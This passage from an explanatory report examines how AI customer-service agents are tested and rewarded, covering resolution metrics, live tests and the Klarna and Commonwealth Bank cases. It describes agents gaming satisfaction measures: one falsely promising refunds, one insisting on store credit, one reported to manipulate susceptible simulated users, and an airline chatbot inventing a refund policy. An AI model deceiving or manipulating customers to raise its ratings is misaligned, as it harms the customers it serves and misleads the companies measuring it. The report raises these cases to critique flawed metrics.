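The simulated customer was less informative about human salespeople. Those with one to three years' experience scored 6.1, well below Javo, and more experienced ones scored 6.9. In live chats on 20 of the sites, Javo and the sites' own staff converted almost the same share of customers (11.26% and 11.20%). The two tests used different salespeople, and the sites' staff knew their own products, so the mismatch doesn't necessarily reflect a flaw in the simulated customer. But a company that relied on the benchmark might have expected Javo to outsell its less experienced employees.

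These results need independent confirmation. Tannenbaum, the sole author, runs the company that operates Javo, and the study had no public registration or independent statistical review. Javo earned 10.0% more revenue per visitor than no agent and 16.9% more than the general-purpose agent, against an expected 1% to 4%. Together, these figures surprisingly imply that the general-purpose agent earned about 6% less than no agent.

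At ByteDance, judge models supplied most of the reward. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Multiple Goals*, trained a sales agent and a customer-service agent on scores for naturalness, accuracy and other qualities. In offline tests of customer service, the naturalness score was 1.35, compared with 0.78 for a model trained only to imitate past replies. In a 14-day A/B test, user satisfaction rose by 1.12% and transfers to humans fell by 1.83%. Sales conversions rose by 16.5%. The live comparison was with older systems, one that followed a script and one that looked up stock answers, so a language model without this reward might have produced much of the same gain.

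Other published tests address narrower questions. *Reward-Driven Interaction* (2025) compares two satisfaction predictors that decided whether DuerOS, Baidu's voice assistant, should ask a clarifying question. In general question answering, the better predictor identified 15 dissatisfied sessions and the other 7. Expert annotators, not the users, judged whether the sessions were dissatisfied. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) reports live gains for a customer-service model trained by reinforcement learning, especially on complex requests about identity and compliance. *SimGym* (2026) claims that simulated shoppers can reliably predict A/B results, but its tests compare online shop designs, not conversational agents.

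### What a short test leaves out

A live test can measure how a model affects what people do if it includes a suitable comparison group. In Li and colleagues' sales test, the agent achieved about 89% of the conversion rate of human callers, but only about 60% of their gain over making no call. These figures imply that people who received no call converted at about 73% of the rate of those called by humans. Without the no-call group, the company would have credited its agent with many sales that would have happened anyway.

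The result still depends on what the company measures and for how long. Suppose an agent falsely tells customers that their refunds are on the way, and each customer complains after ten days. In a 14-day test with the same number of new customers each day, only customers from the first four days would complain before it ended. The company would record about 29% of the complaints, but all of the good ratings that customers gave on the evening they talked to the agent.

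The company can reduce this problem by following customers after the test ends. Tannenbaum subtracted refunds and cancellations from revenue for another 30 days and compared return rates and complaints. Both were slightly lower with Javo than without an agent (4.0% against 4.1% for returns, and 0.18 against 0.20 complaints per 1,000 visitors). If the study is accurate, these figures are better evidence that the extra sales served customers than any rating given in the chat. They still wouldn't reveal a customer who regretted the purchase but kept it.

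Averages can also hide harm to a small group. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to manipulate the 2% of simulated users who were susceptible. If a live agent did the same, and half of those users left a service they would otherwise have kept, the share of all users who stay would fall by one percentage point, for example from 50% to 49%. A test would need about 40,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, and would have to run long enough for them to leave. Meanwhile, the same users' good ratings would raise the average approval score.

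Longer tests are useful for judging a finished model, but they don't easily provide a reward for training the next one. Han and colleagues found that long-term outcomes, such as whether users stay, are harder to predict from a model's replies than heart reactions are. OpenAI has promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, and it faces the same difficulty.

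## Customer-service deployments where reported results did not hold

Most companies that use AI agents for customer service publish a few figures, such as the share of chats the agent handled, rather than a controlled test. Outsiders usually learn more only if the company publicly changes course. Two well-known examples are Klarna, a Swedish payments company, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, where outsiders can compare the company's measure of success with what followed.

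Neither case shows how training on simulated customers or predicted satisfaction affects an agent. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a page about the assistant that runs on OpenAI's models, doesn't say whether the assistant was trained on such outcomes, and Commonwealth Bank's statement about its job cuts doesn't say how its voice bot was trained. The cases are still relevant because companies already collect figures like these, and a developer who needs a reward might well start from them.

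### Four ways to count a resolution

Companies that sell customer-service agents often charge for each resolved conversation, so their terms have to define a resolution. Intercom, which sells an agent called Fin, counts a confirmed resolution when the customer indicates that Fin's last answer was satisfactory, for example by writing "Ok thanks". It counts an assumed resolution when the customer leaves after that answer without asking for more help. Under an earlier version of its terms, Intercom charged $0.99 for either kind. It now charges for "outcomes", which include resolutions and other actions that a company has set Fin up to complete.

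Other vendors wait to see whether the customer comes back. SparrowDesk counts a conversation as resolved only if 24 hours pass without another exchange, and it excludes conversations handed to a human. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* sets the wait at 72 hours and also requires an AI evaluation to find the agent's response relevant. The bill therefore depends partly on a judge model, although a relevant response can still be wrong.

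Containment is the share of conversations that never reach a human employee, so a customer who gives up counts as contained. Intercom's reports for clients list a related measure, the deflection rate, separately from the rates of confirmed and assumed resolution.

The table applies all four counts to ten invented conversations at the shop that sold the broken grinder. The second count includes confirmed resolutions, as Intercom's total does. The last count requires 24 hours without further contact and excludes conversations that reached an employee.

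| What happens | Confirmed | Confirmed or assumed | Contained | No repeat contact | Problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refunds the card; customer writes "That helped" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent refunds the card; customer leaves without replying | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent gives the right delivery date; customer writes "thanks" and asks about another order that evening | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
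| Agent passes the chat to an employee, who refunds the card | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Agent insists on store credit; customer writes "ok, fine" and never orders again | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent falsely says the refund is on its way; customer writes "thank you" and complains two days later | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent gives the wrong returns address; customer leaves and phones the next morning | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
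| Agent repeats a help article; customer leaves and asks her bank to reverse the charge | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Customer asks for an employee, waits and gives up | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Customer reaches an employee, who can't help either | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **4** | **7** | **8** | **6** | **4** |

The same ten conversations therefore give a resolution rate between 40% and 80%. The agent solved three of the problems alone, and an employee solved a fourth.

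The confirmed rate happens to match the share of problems solved, but the two count different conversations. Two of the four customers who confirmed a resolution never got the refund they wanted. A manager who looks only at the monthly rate would miss these errors, but an agent trained on these labels would be rewarded for insisting on store credit and for making a false promise.

Waiting longer helps a little. A 72-hour limit would exclude the customer who complained after two days, but it would still miss the bank dispute and the customer who never orders again. Waiting also excludes the customer who came back about a different order, even though the agent had answered her first question correctly. None of the four counts includes chats that the agent passes to an employee who then solves the problem. That is reasonable for billing, but using these counts as a reward would discourage the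 agent from handing over conversations it can't deal with.

A chat can also count as resolved when the chatbot has made an error that the customer won't discover until later, such as when a promised refund fails to arrive. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, recalls an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, which cost the airline $880.

Published checks of vendors' counts are rare and small. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's customer forum, one of its clients reviewed four weeks of tickets. Fin had taken part in 40, and the software had marked 16 of them as resolved, a rate of 40%. The client judged that Fin had not solved 9 of the 16, which leaves 7 out of 40, or 17.5%. (The post gives 12.5%.)

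On the same forum, bosbeest says that when employees see that Fin's answer is wrong, they reply before the customer can ask for a human, and the software then records an assumed resolution. Another participant says that Intercom doesn't bill for an assumed resolution if the customer contacts the company again and talks to an employee within 24 hours. That exception wouldn't apply here, because the customer never contacted the company again. These complaints show that the count can be badly wrong for a particular client, but not how often.

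### Klarna

Klarna launched its assistant in early 2024 and announced that the assistant had handled two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats in its first month. According to OpenAI, that was 2.3 million conversations, equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were reportedly as satisfied as with human agents, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and resolving a request took under 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit in 2024.

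OpenAI's page doesn't specify how long Klarna waited before deciding that a customer had not come back, but it can't have been long, because the results were reported after one month. The page also omits how many customers rated their chats, which matters because customers who don't answer surveys may be less satisfied.

The comparison with human agents also depends on which requests each handled. Julie Geller, an analyst quoted by CX Dive (2025), says that the assistant takes the frequent, simple requests, and that satisfaction generally holds steady when a company automates the right ones. Suppose human agents satisfy 90% of customers with simple requests and 70% of those with difficult ones. If half of their chats are simple, they average 80%. An assistant that receives only simple requests and satisfies 80% of customers would seem as good as the human agents, although it does 10 points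 worse than they do on simple requests. A difference in difficulty could also explain part of the drop from 11 minutes to 2.

Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tried the assistant in 2024. Ivanova reports that he was underwhelmed because it recited the company's documents and soon passed him to a human, acting "basically as a filter". However, he praised it for not making things up.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that customers should always be able to speak to a person (*Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, The Star, 2025). He said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". The new human-support program had only two people working in it at the time, and its long-term aim was to replace the few thousand agents Klarna uses through outside companies, not the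 AI assistant, though many headlines presented the change as the chatbot's failure. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was "very much still AI-first".

About a week later, Siemiatkowski disputed the headlines in an interview with Kantrowitz (*Klarna CEO*, 2025). He said the assistant was handling about 1.3 million errands a month, previously the work of about 800 people, and could now explain to customers why Klarna had refused them a service, which it couldn't do at launch. The company told Kantrowitz that the assistant covered two-thirds of chats, matched human agents on satisfaction, had 25% fewer repeat inquiries and took 2 minutes instead of 11. These figures match those from the first month, so it is unclear whether Klarna had measured them again.

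The comparisons with staff numbers are also hard to check. In 2024, 2.3 million conversations were said to equal the work of 700 people, or about 3,300 per person per month, and in 2025, 1.3 million errands the work of 800 people, or about 1,600 per person. An errand might take more than one conversation, but neither account explains the difference.

CX Dive reports that Klarna's customer service costs fell from $0.32 per transaction in the first quarter of 2023 to $0.19 two years later, while satisfaction remained steady by the company's own account. However, Fintech Takes points out that the decline began before the assistant existed. Klarna spent $287 million on customer service and operations in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024, so costs fell by 16% in the year before the launch and by 15% in the year of the launch. The assistant may have kept the decline going, but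 simply comparing costs before and after the launch would overstate its effect.

In September 2025, Siemiatkowski again said that Klarna had gone too far. According to Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025), he said the company had "over indexed a little bit" on using AI to cut costs and had been correcting this for six months. He was referring to the whole company, including marketing and software. Two months later, he said the assistant had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). In February 2026, he said in Reuters' *Sweden's Klarna swings to loss as fast growth hikes costs* (2026) that more and more of Klarna's jobs would be about relationships with merchants and consumers.

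By July 2026, he was denying that Klarna had backtracked. In Semafor's *Klarna on the fight for ‘top of wallet’* (2026), he said the assistant did the work of about 850 agents and that human service would become "a VIP thing". He conceded that Klarna had historically judged customer service mainly by cost, and said it now had to recruit different people and pay them accordingly.

These statements are mostly compatible. Klarna expanded the assistant but also decided that it had spent too little on human customer service. Siemiatkowski's 2025 comments sounded more critical of AI than his later explanation, but Klarna has reported no fall in customers' satisfaction with the assistant. The case therefore doesn't refute the 2024 figures, nearly all of which come from Klarna.

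If the figures are right, a company can do well on satisfaction, speed and repeat inquiries and still conclude that its service isn't good enough. One reason may be that an average over mostly simple questions gives little weight to the customers who most need a person. Siemiatkowski told Semafor that customers who consider a decision unfair often won't accept it from a robot. Training an agent to raise the average rating would give it little reward for serving these customers better.

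### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because of a new voice bot. Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) quotes the bank as saying its investment in AI made it easier and faster for customers to get help.

The Finance Sector Union disputed the bank's figures. According to the union, as reported in Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but union members said calls were rising. The union's *WIN* adds that the bank was offering staff overtime and telling team leaders to answer calls. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because, it said, the bank would not be open about call volumes.

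The bank reversed the cuts on 21 August. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologized to the 45 employees. They could keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. The Finance Sector Union says management admitted it had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for months. The bank's statement to Information Age doesn't mention call volumes.

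Both claims about the calls could be true. Suppose employees answer 50,000 calls a week. If demand then grows by 3,000 calls and the bot handles 2,000, employees answer 51,000, which is more than before but fewer than the 53,000 they would answer without the bot. To measure the bot's effect, the bank would need a comparison group, such as a random share of callers sent straight to employees.

Even if the bank's figure was correct, it doesn't easily explain 45 job cuts. If 45 people shared 2,000 calls a week, each would handle about nine per working day, which would fill the day only if each call lasted most of an hour.

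A fall in calls would also not prove that the bot had solved callers' problems, since some callers might have given up. Callers the bot didn't help may have called back and added to the total, but neither side said in its statement what the extra calls were about. The bank reversed its decision on jobs but did not say in its statement that it was withdrawing the bot. The case is therefore evidence of a poor staffing forecast, but not of how well the bot served callers.

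### Surveys of companies and customers

Surveys cover many more companies, but they measure different things. In 2026, Sinch, which sells communications services to businesses, commissioned a survey of more than 2,500 leaders in the field. TechRadar's *'The most advanced organizations aren’t failing less; they’re seeing failures sooner'* reports that 62% had AI agents for customer communications in live use, and that 74% had rolled back or shut down at least one such agent for governance reasons. Governance here means control over what an agent does and which data it exposes.

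According to ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service*, the most common reasons for withdrawing agents were concerns about exposing customers' data (31%), false statements or risks to the brand (22%), and being unable to audit what the agent had done (16%). False statements affect whether customers get the right help, but the survey didn't measure satisfaction or resolution. A company could have withdrawn an agent for revealing a customer's address even if customers liked the agent.

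The 74% is also a share of companies, not agents. If 100 companies each had ten agents and 74 of those companies withdrew one agent each, the survey would give 74%, although 7.4% of the agents had been withdrawn. Neither article says whether the percentage covers everyone in the survey or only companies that had deployed an agent. Sinch has a commercial interest in the subject. Its chief product officer told ITPro that engineers spend too much time building safety systems, many of which their communications infrastructure should provide.

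ITPro compares Sinch's figure with a 2025 analysis by Gartner, a research and consulting firm, which suggested that companies were retreating from AI in customer service and rehiring people. But the article gives no sample, question or percentage from Gartner, so the comparison can't confirm Sinch's figure. Companies can also hire people without withdrawing an AI agent, as Klarna did when it recruited human agents while expanding its assistant.

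In May 2026, Liveops, a company that sells the services of human agents, surveyed 1,000 adults in the United States who had used both automated and human support in the previous six months (Liveops, 2026). The biggest annoyance for 28% was getting a quick first response but then having to contact the company again, while only 9% said that a quick response mattered most. Fifty-nine percent said handovers were difficult because they had to explain the problem again.

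The answers suggest that response time is a poor substitute for resolution, and that repeat contact is worth measuring. But Liveops asked people what they preferred and didn't check whether their problems had stayed solved. It is hard to find independent research that follows customers after they talk to a company's AI agent and compares their outcomes with the company's own resolution rate.

### Why public reversals are a biased sample

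The Klarna and Commonwealth Bank cases became well known partly for reasons unrelated to how their agents performed. Klarna had promoted its assistant heavily and was preparing to go public. Commonwealth Bank had tied its voice bot to specific job cuts, which a union challenged. Companies that quietly replace a bad agent, or whose agents work without incident, don't make headlines.

This selection can bias the public record as much as non-response can bias a survey. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agent deployments fail. If 20% of the failures and 2% of the successes reach the news, the public hears of 20 failures and 18 successes, so more than half of deployments appear to fail instead of 10%. Selection can also make failures look rarer than they are. If companies hide most failures and advertise their successes, so that 5% of failures and 10% of successes become public, the public hears of 5 failures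 and 90 successes.

In the Sinch survey, 81% of companies that described their safeguards as fully mature had withdrawn an agent, compared with 74% overall. Sinch attributes the difference to these companies noticing failures sooner. That is plausible, but the survey doesn't test it, and these companies may instead have deployed more agents and so had more to withdraw. If a company has never withdrawn an agent, that doesn't show the agent works well, because the company may not have checked closely.

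Deployments that held up need the same scrutiny. Klarna says its assistant has stayed in service for more than two years and taken on harder requests. It also says the assistant matches human agents on customer satisfaction, but there is no published comparison on the same kinds of request. The live tests at Keeta and on the websites that used Javo are better evidence because they compared agents on real customers over the same period, though the companies behind them might have been less willing to publish a disappointing result.
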